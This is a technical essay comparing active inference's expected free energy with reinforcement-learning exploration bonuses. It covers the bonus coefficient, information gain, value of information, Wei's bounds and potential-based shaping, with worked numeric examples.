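Sajid and colleagues listed the missing bonus coefficient as a difference between active inference and RL. Suppose, though, that a designer starts with an ordinary reward $R(o)$ and turns it into a preference distribution:

$$\tilde P(o) \propto \exp\big(\lambda R(o)\big).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how sharp the preferences are. At zero the agent is indifferent, and as $\lambda$ grows nearly all the probability goes to the best observation. The logarithm of $\tilde P(o)$ is $\lambda R(o)$ minus a constant, so the one-step reward becomes $\lambda R + \mathrm{IG}$, again minus a constant. Dividing by $\lambda$ does not change which policy is best, so the agent in effect maximizes

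$$R(b,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{IG}(b,a).$$

The bonus coefficient is $\eta = 1/\lambda$. Active inference papers often build preferences from utilities without writing a $\lambda$, which implicitly sets it to 1, so the scale of the utilities determines the relative weight of epistemic value. If the designer doubles every utility, an RL agent without a bonus behaves as before, but an active inference agent gives epistemic value half as much weight relative to the task.

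An agent with one move can either eat a snack, which has a reward of 1 but gives no information, or read a perfect cue, which has no reward but reveals which of two equally likely answers is correct. The three possible observations are the snack and the two readings of the cue. The snack's pragmatic value is exactly $\lambda$ nats higher than the cue's, and the cue always provides 0.693 nats of information.

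| $\lambda$ | Preferred probability of the snack | Preferred probability of each reading | Snack's lead in pragmatic value | Better choice under EFE | Equivalent bonus coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 27% | 0.5 | Cue | 2 |
| 1 | 58% | 21% | 1 | Snack | 1 |
| 2 | 79% | 11% | 2 | Snack | 0.5 |

An RL agent with the coefficient in the last column makes the same choice as the active inference agent in every row. With a coefficient of 2, the cue is worth $2 \times 0.693 = 1.386$ against the snack's 1. The active inference agent switches between the cue and the snack at $\lambda = 0.693$, where its preferences make the snack exactly twice as probable as either reading. Pragmatic value and information gain share a unit, as Schwartenbeck and colleagues emphasized, but the designer still decides how many nats a snack is worth when choosing $\lambda$.

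The equivalence is exact for an agent that always takes the best option. If an agent instead chooses options with probability proportional to $\exp(-\mathrm{EFE}/\beta)$, raising $\lambda$ also makes its choices less random. To imitate it, an RL agent needs a bonus coefficient of $1/\lambda$ and a choice temperature of $\beta/\lambda$. In active inference, $\lambda$ therefore controls both the relative weight of the bonus and the randomness of choice. This is tidier than using two numbers, as RL does, but an engineer may want to adjust the two separately.

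Wei shows that when the agent can see the state directly, the one-step reward similarly reduces to the expected task reward plus $1/\lambda$ times the entropy of the next state. This entropy term made the 70% gamble attractive in the earlier example. RL researchers know this objective too, as distribution matching, and have used it to improve exploration.

A defender could still say that $\lambda$, unlike $\eta$, has a meaning. A preference distribution describes how often the agent should be in each condition. For an animal, one might estimate this from data such as the range of its body temperature. I find this more persuasive for biology than for engineering, because the designer of an artificial agent has no such data and, as Wei concludes, has to choose the sharpness to balance reward and information.

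### Information gain in RL before 2015

According to Wei, expected free energy first appeared in a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues on active inference and epistemic value. Twenty years earlier, in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) had trained an agent with information gain as its only reward. The agent counted how often each action in each state led to each next state and used the frequencies as its estimates of the transition probabilities. After every step, the algorithm measured how much the estimates had changed and used the result as the reward for Q-learning. Storck and colleagues tried three measures of change: the sum of absolute differences, the difference in entropy and the KL divergence. All three shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of visits.

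Their small test environment had ten states with ten actions each. In nine of the states every action had a fixed result, and in the tenth every action led to a random state, so most of what the agent could learn was in the tenth. At first the curious agent did worse than one that acted at random. After 1,024 steps, the total divergence of its estimates from the true probabilities was 67.7, compared with 3.0 for the random agent. Once it had found where it could learn, it overtook the random agent, and after 262,144 steps the total was 0.35 for the curious agent and 1.07 for the random one. In a larger environment with a hundred states, the curious agent needed about 26 million steps to recover nearly all the information available, and the random agent needed 1.6 billion.

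*VASE* (2019), which proposes its own exploration bonus, credits Storck and colleagues with the first use in RL of Bayesian surprise, another name for information gain. That is slightly generous, because they compared successive point estimates, with no probability distribution over the parameters. They also left out the task reward, so they didn't need a coefficient. They called the balance between exploring and exploiting an open problem and reported that curiosity sped up reward collection in one environment and slowed it down in another.

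In 2011, Yi Sun, Faustino Gomez and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a method that matches epistemic value more closely. As Houthooft and colleagues describe it, the agent keeps a belief about the dynamics of its environment and chooses the actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty about them the most. If the exact belief is tractable, the agent can optimize this expected information gain directly. It therefore values information before acting, the feature that proponents of active inference stress.

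Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning* (2012), combined return with predictive information, which is the mutual information between the current state-action pair and the next state. Predictive information is high when the agent visits varied states and can predict where each action leads. Their objective adds the return multiplied by a number $\alpha$, so the weight is on the reward, as $\lambda$ is in active inference. They suggest that a robot could set $\alpha$ from its battery charge, as an analogue of hunger.

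Predictive information remains after the agent has learned its environment. Still and Precup give the example of a world with one reliable state, where the agent can choose to stay or leave, and one unreliable state, from which either action leads to a random state. If reward is ignored, the best policy is to stay in the reliable state three times out of four, for as long as the agent runs. An agent that sought information about the parameters would gain nothing more from either state once it had learned them. Still and Precup's paper is therefore a precedent for deriving a trade-off between curiosity and reward from one objective, but not for the formula of epistemic value.

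Most of this history concerns information about unknown dynamics, which corresponds to novelty. Salience, or information about the current hidden state, has its own precedents in planning research. Wei describes a 1996 method by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien for a mobile robot. When its belief was too uncertain, the robot chose the action expected to leave the least uncertainty at the next step, and otherwise it pursued its goal. The robot switched between these two aims, whereas expected free energy adds them together.

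### VIME's bonus and the novelty term

VIME, which Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, appeared too late to settle who came first, but its formula allows the most direct comparison. Its reward is

$$r'(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = r(s_t,a_t) + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\theta \mid \xi_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\theta \mid \xi_t)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ again stands for the model's parameters, and $\xi_t$ is the agent's history up to time $t$. If the agent can see the state, novelty is the same divergence, averaged in advance over the transitions the agent thinks possible.

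VIME's average bonus over many visits also weights the information gained from each outcome by its probability, but the weights are the true probabilities instead of the agent's own. The two averages can differ greatly if the agent is wrong. Suppose the rat in the T-maze began with all reward probabilities equally likely and has found food in the risky arm on all nine of its visits. Finding food again would yield 0.004 nats of information, and finding the arm empty would yield 0.378. The rat thinks an empty arm is unlikely, so it expects to gain about 0.038 nats from the next visit. If the nine rewards were luck and the arm really has food half the time, the average gain from that visit is 0.191 nats, five times as much. VIME cannot value information before a visit, but its bonus does reflect how often outcomes that the agent thought unlikely actually occur.

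In practice VIME departs further from the formula. Exactly updating a belief about all the weights of a neural network is infeasible, so Houthooft and colleagues keep a mean and a spread for each weight and approximate the update after every transition. They then divide the divergence by its typical size on recent runs. A typical bonus stays near $\eta$ throughout training, however little the agent is learning, whereas novelty fades. They argue that the effect is the same because, once the model is fully learned, the bonus is equal for all transitions and so favours no action. Proponents present the fading of curiosity as a benefit of expected free energy, but it depends on how one scales the term.

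Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three control tasks that give no reward until the agent has done something difficult, such as swinging a pole upright. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and a bonus for prediction error also performed poorly. With VIME, the agent succeeded in most cases. When the task was to drive a car out of a valley, a wide range of coefficients worked well, although the agent explored at the expense of reward if the coefficient was too large and the bonus was useless if it was too small. The coefficient may matter less in some tasks than the debate about it suggests. It remains a nuisance in general, though, and *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) still calls the best balance between curiosity and external reward an unanswered question, 26 years after Storck and colleagues left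 it open.

VIME's bonus also has more than one rationale. Schmidhuber had defined curiosity as progress in compressing experience, so the agent seeks data that help it describe its history more briefly. Houthooft and colleagues show that, if the approximate belief is exact, this progress equals VIME's KL divergence with the two arguments swapped. They found no significant difference between the two versions in experiments. Different first principles can evidently lead to almost the same bonus, so even a sound derivation of epistemic value from free energy would not make the resulting behaviour distinctive.

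### Millidge's assessment

Beren Millidge, who co-wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, began his doctorate hoping that active inference would fix some weaknesses of RL. At the time, active inference agents could solve only small problems, typically on grids. He replaced their hand-built probability tables with neural networks, and the larger agents worked, with results similar to those of deep RL. He concluded that both approaches treat decision-making as Bayesian inference and differ mainly in how they represent reward in the model. He came to regard them as essentially equivalent, so that an algorithm from either can be adapted to the other.

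Exploration was the one area where proponents claimed an advantage for active inference, so Millidge spent much of his doctorate on the information term. He concluded that expected free energy does not follow from a standard Bayesian treatment of action. This dispute about derivations is separate from the match between the formulas. He found a principled source for such terms in objectives where the agent tries to match a desired distribution instead of maximizing utility. But he sees no particular practical advantage in this over adding an exploration bonus to an RL algorithm where needed. He also considers the evidence from neuroscience weak.

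He still values the Bayesian perspective for relating existing algorithms and suggesting new objectives, and he thinks the discrete models common in active inference are a good language for describing and predicting behaviour. He welcomes research into forms of inference richer than the standard training of neural networks. He also expects some of these ideas to help with AI alignment, where he attributes several problems to systems that represent their uncertainty about goals badly. He says he knows the field best as it stood around 2021. His judgement is more credible because he built the agents himself and had hoped for the opposite result, but similar scores from a few agents are only modest evidence about a whole framework.

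### Reward maximization as a special case

Defenders can accept that the two frameworks translate into each other and reply that RL may therefore be a part of active inference. The main source for this reply is *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), by Lance Da Costa and colleagues. In Wei's account of their result, an agent moves from matching a distribution towards maximizing reward as the sharpness $\lambda$ grows.

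Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines the broader claim that active inference contains expected utility theory as a special case. He quotes proponents who believe one could in principle rewrite any RL algorithm as an active inference algorithm. He objects that they compare their agent with an artificially weak baseline. For instance, he points out that in a T-maze like the mouse's, an agent seeking only reward should also consult the cue.

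In another of their mazes, the agent has two moves and can correct a mistake. Guessing yields 2 or 0 with equal probability, and going to the cue first yields 1, so an agent that maximizes expected reward is indifferent between them. Proponents treated this indifference as a defect of expected utility. Kuhn replies that it is a defect only of a risk-neutral agent. If utility is the square root of reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and looking has a utility of 1. This answers the example but does not reproduce epistemic value, because a risk-averse agent looks at the cue to avoid a gamble and would ignore a cue unrelated to its reward.

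Kuhn also describes a paraglider choosing between two mountains. One is 1 km high, with a 60% chance of reaching the top, and the other is 1.5 km high, with a 40% chance. Failure on either lands the paraglider in a chasm. The active inference agent is indifferent, while an expected utility agent may prefer either mountain, depending on its attitude to risk. I don't think this example distinguishes the theories. The active inference agent is indifferent because its preferences come from the raw heights, and a designer could instead build them from the same curved utility function that the expected utility agent uses.

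Kuhn then limits the expected utility agent's information processing, as in theories of bounded rationality. If preferences also don't depend on the action taken, the result is identical to active inference when the agent can see the state and slightly different when the state is only partially observable. Because this difference appears where gaining information about hidden states matters, it gives defenders some support against the claim that active inference is merely expected utility. It doesn't help them against the claim that active inference is RL with an information bonus, since Wei's rewriting covers the partially observable case.

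The reply that RL is a special case of active inference supports the renaming view more than it supports that view's opponents. Rewriting any RL algorithm as active inference would show that the language of active inference is general. But anyone who wants to call epistemic value distinctive needs a difference that remains after the rewriting, and according to the reply, such rewriting is always possible. Millidge himself calls RL methods a subset of active inference, and draws no practical consequence from it.

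### Other motivations in the same framework

Most of the literature on active inference presents expected free energy together with the procedure that minimizes it. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, by Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), separates the two. In their reconstruction, the agent infers what each course of action would lead to, scores the predicted consequences with some objective, and selects an action by the score. They found that other objectives can replace expected free energy in the scoring step while many of the original features remain. These include predictive information, empowerment (how much an agent can influence what it later observes), and the drive to gain knowledge that goes back to Storck and colleagues. They also found that the expressions inside expected free energy are similar or identical to those in the alternatives.

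The finding by Biehl and colleagues weakens the view that curiosity belongs to the active inference framework itself. If the same inference and action selection run equally well on empowerment, they do not determine that the agent seeks information. Someone has to choose epistemic value to score actions, much as an RL engineer chooses a bonus. Defenders can still take the finding as a sign of their framework's flexibility, and Biehl and colleagues do present it as an opportunity for both fields. They do not claim that the resulting agents outperform existing methods, and they leave it to later work whether an agent with a different objective is still plausible as a model of the brain.

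## The view that both stand in for the value of information

Writing expected free energy as reward plus a bonus doesn't explain why an agent should seek the bonus. Information is useful even to an agent that maximizes only reward, because knowing more can lead to better choices. According to the third view, most agents leave out some of this benefit when they plan, and both epistemic value and exploration bonuses compensate for the omission. How well they compensate depends on how closely the amount of information corresponds to its usefulness.

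### Why a reward maximizer explores without a bonus

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed pricing information by what a decision maker would give up to have it. Wei uses an extension of this definition for an agent with belief $b$ that can make an observation before it acts:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(b) = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a R(b_o,a) \;-\; \max_a R(b,a).$$

Here $b_o$ is the agent's belief after observing $o$. The sum is the reward the agent expects if it chooses its action after the observation, and the subtracted term is the reward it expects if it chooses without the observation.

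If the agent gets a reward of 1 for going to the correct side, left or right, and nothing otherwise, the value of a cue depends on what the agent already believes.

| Belief in "left" | Cue is right | Information gain (nats) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | always | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 80% of the time | 0.073 | 0 |

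The cue is no use to the agent in the last row because it can change the agent's belief but not its decision. Even if the cue points right, the agent still gives "left" a probability of 0.69 and goes left.

The value of information is never negative, since an agent can always ignore an observation. Wei also proves an upper limit, $R_{\max}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{IG}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size and $\mathrm{IG}$ is the expected information gain. An observation can raise expected reward only by shifting the agent's probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the size of that shift by the square root of the divergence between the old and new probabilities. For the 80% cue and an undecided agent, the limit is 0.62 and the true value is 0.3. A small information gain therefore guarantees a small value, but there is no matching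 lower limit, so an observation with a large gain can still be worthless. Most of the third view's problems come from this missing lower limit.

When there are several decisions to make, the same reasoning leads a reward maximizer to explore. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal has a reward of 21. Crawling to a nearby bush has a reward of −5, and the bush has a one in ten chance of being a better source of food. To complete the example, suppose that a meal at a good bush has a reward of 100, that a bad bush has no food, and that crawling back also has a reward of −5. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, eating the weed forever is worth 210. Moving to the bush for good, whatever it holds, is worth 85 on average. Trying the bush, then staying if it has food and returning if it doesn't, is worth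 219 on average. The caterpillar should therefore explore, even if hunger is its only motive.

With a discount factor of 0.8, the same excursion is worth 81 and staying is worth 105, so the caterpillar should stay on the weed and never find out about the bush. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected reward given its prior, counting the benefit of future learning. Lidayan and colleagues point out that such an agent explores only when it expects exploring to increase its total reward. It may never discover the best behaviour for the world it is in.

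The caterpillar's advantage depends on planning closed-loop, with later actions that depend on what it finds. Wei compares this with open-loop planning through two equations:

$$V(b) = \max_a\Big[R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid b,a)\,V(b_{o'})\Big], \qquad V^{\text{open}}(b) = \max_a\Big[R(b,a) + \gamma V^{\text{open}}(\bar b)\Big].$$

The closed-loop planner averages over the beliefs $b_{o'}$ it might have after the next observation, while the open-loop planner uses one predicted belief $\bar b$, which no observation has updated. The closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop value, and Wei treats the difference as the value of information for a whole sequence of decisions. For the caterpillar, this difference is 9, because no fixed sequence of moves that includes the bush is worth more than staying on the weed.

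### Wei's theorem

Standard active inference plans open-loop and so misses this value. Wei's main theorem is meant to show that epistemic value makes up for part of the loss. It compares two open-loop planners, one that maximizes reward alone and one that minimizes expected free energy and so adds information gain. Both update their beliefs when observations arrive, but they plan as if they never would. Let $L_{\text{open}}$ and $L_{\text{EFE}}$ be the amounts by which their total rewards fall short of the Bayes-optimal policy's. Under the theorem's assumptions,

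$$L_{\text{open}} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\overline{\mathrm{IG}},$$

$$L_{\text{EFE}} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\overline{\mathrm{IG}} - \frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\,\overline{\mathrm{IG}}.$$

$\overline{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. $\epsilon$ measures how much the planner's choices differ from the Bayes-optimal policy's. $C \ge 1$ bounds how much more often the planner reaches any situation than the Bayes-optimal agent does.

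The proof treats the open-loop planner as an agent with a faulty model of its own future beliefs. The loss from this fault at each step is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{IG}}$, where $\mathrm{IG}$ is the information gain. Wei then assumes that the information gain is always at least 2 nats. Since $\sqrt{2x} \le x$ when $x \ge 2$, he can replace the square root with the gain itself. The bonus is also an information gain, but with the opposite sign, so he subtracts it to get the last term of the bound on $L_{\text{EFE}}$.

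Wei reads the theorem as showing that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, and he describes the bounds as conservative. They are so loose that we can learn little about either planner from them. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$, the smallest possible $C$ and an information gain of 2 nats per step, the part of the bound that depends on information is 360 for the planner without the bonus and 320 for the planner with it. But rewards between −1 and 1 add up to a return between −10 and 10 at this discount factor, so no policy can lose more than 20, and lowering the bound from 360 to 320 rules out nothing. Even if the bounds were below 20, the planner with the lower one could still lose more, since an upper bound on a loss isn't an estimate of it. If the information is useless, a planner that ignores it loses nothing, and adding a bonus can't improve its policy and may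 make it worse.

The 2-nat assumption is also hard to meet. Uncertainty about $n$ possible states is at most $\ln n$, which also limits the expected gain, so the hidden state needs at least eight possible values ($\ln 7 = 1.95$, $\ln 8 = 2.08$). None of the cues in the left-or-right example qualifies. The assumption also has to hold at every step. A fixed unknown with a million equally likely values contains 13.8 nats, enough for six such steps. After that, the assumption can hold only if the world keeps changing in ways the agent cannot predict. Wei acknowledges that in many problems the uncertainty disappears after a few steps, and notes that the open-loop, EFE and Bayes-optimal policies then differ very little. He also assumes that $\epsilon$ is no larger with the bonus than without it, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to establish. His reason is that information seeking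 should make the agent more like the Bayes-optimal one.

For small gains, $\sqrt{2x}$ is much larger than $x$, so a bonus equal to the information gain is only a small part of the value the agent might lose by not knowing more. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) shows how this affects an agent that has to learn how its environment responds to its actions. After $N$ visits, the agent's estimate of an action's value may fall short of the truth by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, while novelty shrinks as $1/N$, so the agent's curiosity fades before it knows enough. If the rat in the T-maze visits an arm a hundred times as often, the error in its estimate of the odds falls to about a tenth, but the arm's novelty falls to about a hundredth.

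If the best action does badly by chance on the first few attempts, an agent with a fixed weight on novelty has a constant probability of abandoning it permanently. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the agent's total loss of reward can then grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Taking the square root of novelty, and scaling it by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor, reduces the growth to roughly the square root of the number of steps. Even then, their guarantee is no better than the one for an RL algorithm that derives its bonus from uncertainty about value.

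The guarantee in *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) also depends on the weight given to information. The paper assumes that, at each step, at least one available choice has an expected cost no greater than its information gain times a curiosity coefficient. The gap between the cost the agent predicts for its choice and the true expected cost is then at most the coefficient times the information gain. Since information gains shrink as the agent learns, the assumption can keep holding only if the costs also shrink or the coefficient grows. Neither analysis treats a coefficient fixed at 1 as special.

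### When the planner expects to learn

If information gain is included to compensate for open-loop planning, a closed-loop planner such as "sophisticated" inference shouldn't need it. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) gives an intuitive description of this kind of planning, in which the agent considers what it would believe about the consequences of an action as well as what they would be. In the preprint *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), the agent searches a tree of possible actions and the observations each might produce. It then averages expected free energy over the beliefs it would have at each branch.

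Each step still contributes information gain as well as utility, as *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) writes out. In terms of beliefs and rewards, the recursion is

$$V(b) = \max_a\Big[\tilde R(b,a) + \mathrm{IG}(b,a) + \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid b,a)\,V(b_{o'})\Big].$$

Without $\mathrm{IG}$, this is the Bayes-optimal recursion for a task with a fixed number of steps. The sum over observations already includes every reward the agent could obtain by acting on what it learns, so adding $\mathrm{IG}$ counts the information a second time. Wei accepts that his reading no longer applies here. The improvement in planning therefore removes the third view's justification for epistemic value.

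Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, study this recursion for tasks in which an agent makes observations, at a price, and then commits to a decision. They prove that it is the same as ordinary closed-loop planning with an information reward whose weight is 1. In their version the final decision earns no information reward. With one observation available, the agent therefore observes if

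$$\mathrm{VOI} + \mathrm{IG} > \text{cost},$$

whereas a reward maximizer observes if the value of information alone exceeds the cost. The two disagree only if the observation costs more than it is worth. Suppose an undecided agent can pay 0.4 to see the 80% cue. The value of information is 0.3, so a reward maximizer declines. The EFE agent adds 0.193, accepts, and loses 0.1 on average.

Cooper and Velasquez report too much exploration of this kind in one of their simple test tasks. Of the weights they tried in five environments, a weight of 1 gave the highest reward in two and a weight of 0.5 did in the other three. They describe the weight of 1 as derived rather than tuned, but they enter rewards in their original units, so the scale of the rewards still determines how much information counts.

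They also cite a proof by Da Costa and colleagues that the recursive scheme recovers optimal policies over any finite horizon. The proof is consistent with Wei's conclusion. In Wei's account, the result depends on making preferences ever sharper, so the agent becomes optimal by no longer valuing information for its own sake.

A more limited defence is that an information reward can stand in for value that a real planner misses. Searching the whole tree is usually impossible, so the planner stops after a few steps and leaves out whatever the information would be worth later. Cooper and Velasquez find that planning with a weight of 1 matches or outperforms reward-only planning that looks equally far ahead, which fits this explanation. But if so, the right weight depends on how far the agent can search and how useful the information will be afterwards, and a derivation from free energy includes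 neither.

### Bonuses as signals of value

Lidayan and colleagues apply the third view to RL bonuses in general. They use a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), in which the unknowns are the environment's rewards and the results of the agent's actions. A state of the BAMDP consists of the agent's physical state $s$ and its whole history $h$ of observations, actions and rewards. A policy for the BAMDP chooses actions based on everything that has happened so far, so it is a learning algorithm, and the best policy is the algorithm that explores optimally.

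Ordinary RL algorithms fall short of this for much the same reason as open-loop planners. Lidayan and colleagues model them as choosing, at each moment, the policy with the highest expected return under current beliefs, as if they would follow it forever. Such an algorithm would compare 210 for staying on the weed with 85 for staying at the bush. This comparison leaves out the possibility of switching policies later, which the algorithm would in fact do if it found the bush empty.

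They divide the optimal value of a BAMDP state into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

where $h_0$ is the history at the start. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing. It is high near a known goal and low near an icy cliff. The value of information is the difference that its experience makes. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows the search, while watching television may provide plenty of information that never improves the return.

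This value of information differs slightly from Howard's because it also depends on whether the news is good. With the numbers above, the caterpillar's prospects on the weed are worth 219 before it explores. If it learns that the bush is empty, they fall to 210, so the information has a value of −9, even though it saves further pointless trips. If it learns that the bush is good, they rise to 895, so the information has a value of 676. Only the probability-weighted average of these two values, about 59, corresponds to Howard's definition, which is what the caterpillar should be willing to give up for a clairvoyant's answer before setting out.

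On this account, whether a bonus helps or harms the agent depends on whether it moves the agent's estimates toward or away from the true value of its situation. Lidayan and colleagues classify bonuses by the part of the value they signal. Bonuses for information gain, prediction error or rarely visited states signal the value of information, whereas a reward for getting closer to a goal signals the value of opportunity. A penalty for unpredictable outcomes may help a driverless car avoid erratic traffic, but it would also make the car detour around harmless advertisements in Times Square. Information gain is a good signal when everything the agent can learn about its environment is useful for the task, but it distracts the agent when much of what it can learn is irrelevant.

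On this view, epistemic value and RL bonuses have the same role and the same weakness. The view also explains why no single coefficient is correct in every case for either one. The usefulness of a nat of information depends on the task, the time remaining and the agent's ability to plan, none of which appears in the formula for information gain.

### Bonuses that cannot displace the task

There is a way to add a bonus without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a function $\phi(h)$, called a potential, that rates how desirable the agent's history is, and pays the agent for changes in it:

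$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of this form preserves the best policies if the potential depends on the physical state. Lidayan and colleagues extend the result to potentials that depend on the history, and therefore on what the agent has learned. In the sum of the discounted bonuses, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only $-\phi(h_0)$ remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does. Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse, that any bonus without this form makes a suboptimal learning algorithm look best in some environment.

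They tested this on a system that learns how to explore by training agents on pairs of slot machines. In each pair, one machine paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the agent had ten pulls. They based the system's bonus on how often an agent pulled the first machine that had paid out. When the count itself was the bonus, the trained agents stuck with that machine even if it was the worse one. The system learned faster with the count as a potential than with no bonus, and it still ended up with the best strategy.

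Most RL systems learn a fixed policy instead of a way to explore. For these, Lidayan and colleagues also require that the potential never decrease during training and that it stay below some limit. Its increases therefore shrink toward zero, and the bonus eventually loses its influence. In one test, an agent chose among a hundred levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more of them and still settled on the correct one. With a bonus for varied behaviour, it kept switching between the correct lever and the others.

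They found a similar contrast in Mountain Car, where a car has to climb one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. When the bonus directly rewarded distance from the bottom of the valley, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When the potential was the greatest distance reached so far, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus.

Information gain can have the required form when the unknown is fixed. Let the potential be minus the entropy $H_t$ of the agent's belief about the unknown after step $t$. Without discounting, the bonus is $H_{t-1} - H_t$, and its expected value is the information gain. Over $T$ steps the bonuses add up to

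$$(H_0 - H_1) + (H_1 - H_2) + \dots + (H_{T-1} - H_T) = H_0 - H_T.$$

The match holds only on average. If an agent is 90% sure of "left" and the 80% reliable cue points right, its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.617 nats, so the potential-based bonus is negative. VIME's bonus is still positive, because it is the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after the cue.

The sum also shows how an information bonus can still make an agent do worse at its task. The starting entropy $H_0$ is fixed, but the final entropy $H_T$ depends on what the agent does. If the agent would eventually learn everything under any policy, the total is the same for all of them and the bonus does not change which is best. If time runs out first, the bonus favours policies that leave less uncertainty at the end, even if the task suffers.

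Discounting removes the final term but requires a correction. Putting the same potential into the formula for $F$ gives

$$F = (H_{t-1} - H_t) + (1-\gamma)H_t,$$

so the designer would have to pay the agent a small amount at each step for the uncertainty that remains. This exactly offsets the advantage of learning sooner. The total is then $H_0$ under every policy, and a perfect planner has no reason to take the bonus into account. It can help only an agent that hasn't yet learned to plan for the value of information, which is just the role that the third view assigns to it. Neither VIME nor expected free energy includes this correction.

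Information gain can fail both conditions for ordinary RL, although Lidayan and colleagues list it among the bonuses that naturally meet them. A surprising observation can raise the entropy, so the potential doesn't always increase. For a parameter that can take any value in a range, such as the probability of a reward, the entropy also keeps falling without limit as data accumulate, even though the gain per visit tends to zero.

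If the hidden state changes, the sum no longer reduces to a start term and an end term. Suppose someone tosses a coin under a cup at every step, and the agent can lift the cup to look. Each look yields 0.693 nats, and the next toss restores the uncertainty. Epistemic value rewards every look but subtracts nothing when the agent becomes uncertain again. The agent can therefore gain 0.693 nats per step for as long as it runs, and with a coefficient of 1 it prefers this to any task with a reward below 0.693 per step. A potential-based version would subtract the uncertainty that each toss restores, so repeated looking would bring no net gain. Salience therefore doesn't have this safe form when the hidden state keeps changing, even in expectation.

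### Choosing between two notes

One observation can provide more information than another and still be less useful, as a small example shows. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent may read one of two notes before opening a box. Note B identifies the box with the prize. Note C reveals a fact unrelated to the prize, with eight equally likely values. The prize is worth $\lambda$, an empty box is worth nothing, and the agent has no preference among the things either note might reveal.

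A Bayes-optimal agent reads B, then opens the right box and receives $\lambda$. If it read C instead, it would have to guess and would expect $\lambda/2$. The value of information is $\lambda/2$ for B and zero for C.

Closed-loop expected free energy adds the information. Reading B yields $\ln 2$ nats, and opening the box afterwards reveals nothing new, so the total is $\lambda + \ln 2$. Reading C yields $\ln 8 = 3\ln 2$ nats. The agent then opens a box at random, which also tells it where the prize was, for another $\ln 2$. The total for C is $\lambda/2 + 4\ln 2$. The agent reads B only if

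$$\lambda + \ln 2 > \frac{\lambda}{2} + 4\ln 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \lambda > 6\ln 2 \approx 4.16.$$

An open-loop agent expects to open the box with a belief of one half, whichever note it reads. It therefore counts $\lambda/2$ for the prize and $\ln 2$ for opening the box in both cases. This makes B worth $\lambda/2 + 2\ln 2$ and C worth $\lambda/2 + 4\ln 2$. The agent reads C however valuable the prize is, even though it counts the location of the prize twice under B, once for reading the note and once for opening the box.

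| $\lambda$ | Closed-loop: B | Closed-loop: C | Open-loop: B | Open-loop: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.69 | 3.77 | 2.39 | 3.77 |
| 4 | 4.69 | 4.77 | 3.39 | 4.77 |
| 6 | 6.69 | 5.77 | 4.39 | 5.77 |

At the threshold, the preference distribution makes finding the prize 64 times as probable as finding an empty box. If the irrelevant fact had $n$ possible values, that ratio would have to exceed $n^2$. A $\lambda$ that works for one set of distractions can therefore fail when an irrelevant fact has more possible values.

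The bonus makes the open-loop agent do worse. Without it, the agent is indifferent between the notes. If it picks at random, half the time it reads B, updates its belief and opens the right box, so it receives three quarters of the prize's value on average. With the bonus, it always reads C and receives half on average. Wei's theorem doesn't cover this case because B provides less than his threshold of 2 nats, although C provides 2.08.

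An RL agent with a prize worth 1 and a bonus coefficient of $\eta = 1/\lambda$ makes the same choices as the active inference agent if it plans the same way. It reads B only when $\eta$ is below 0.24 if it plans closed-loop, and reads C at every positive $\eta$ if it plans open-loop. This supports the claim that epistemic value and bonuses play the same role, but here both are poor substitutes for the value of information.

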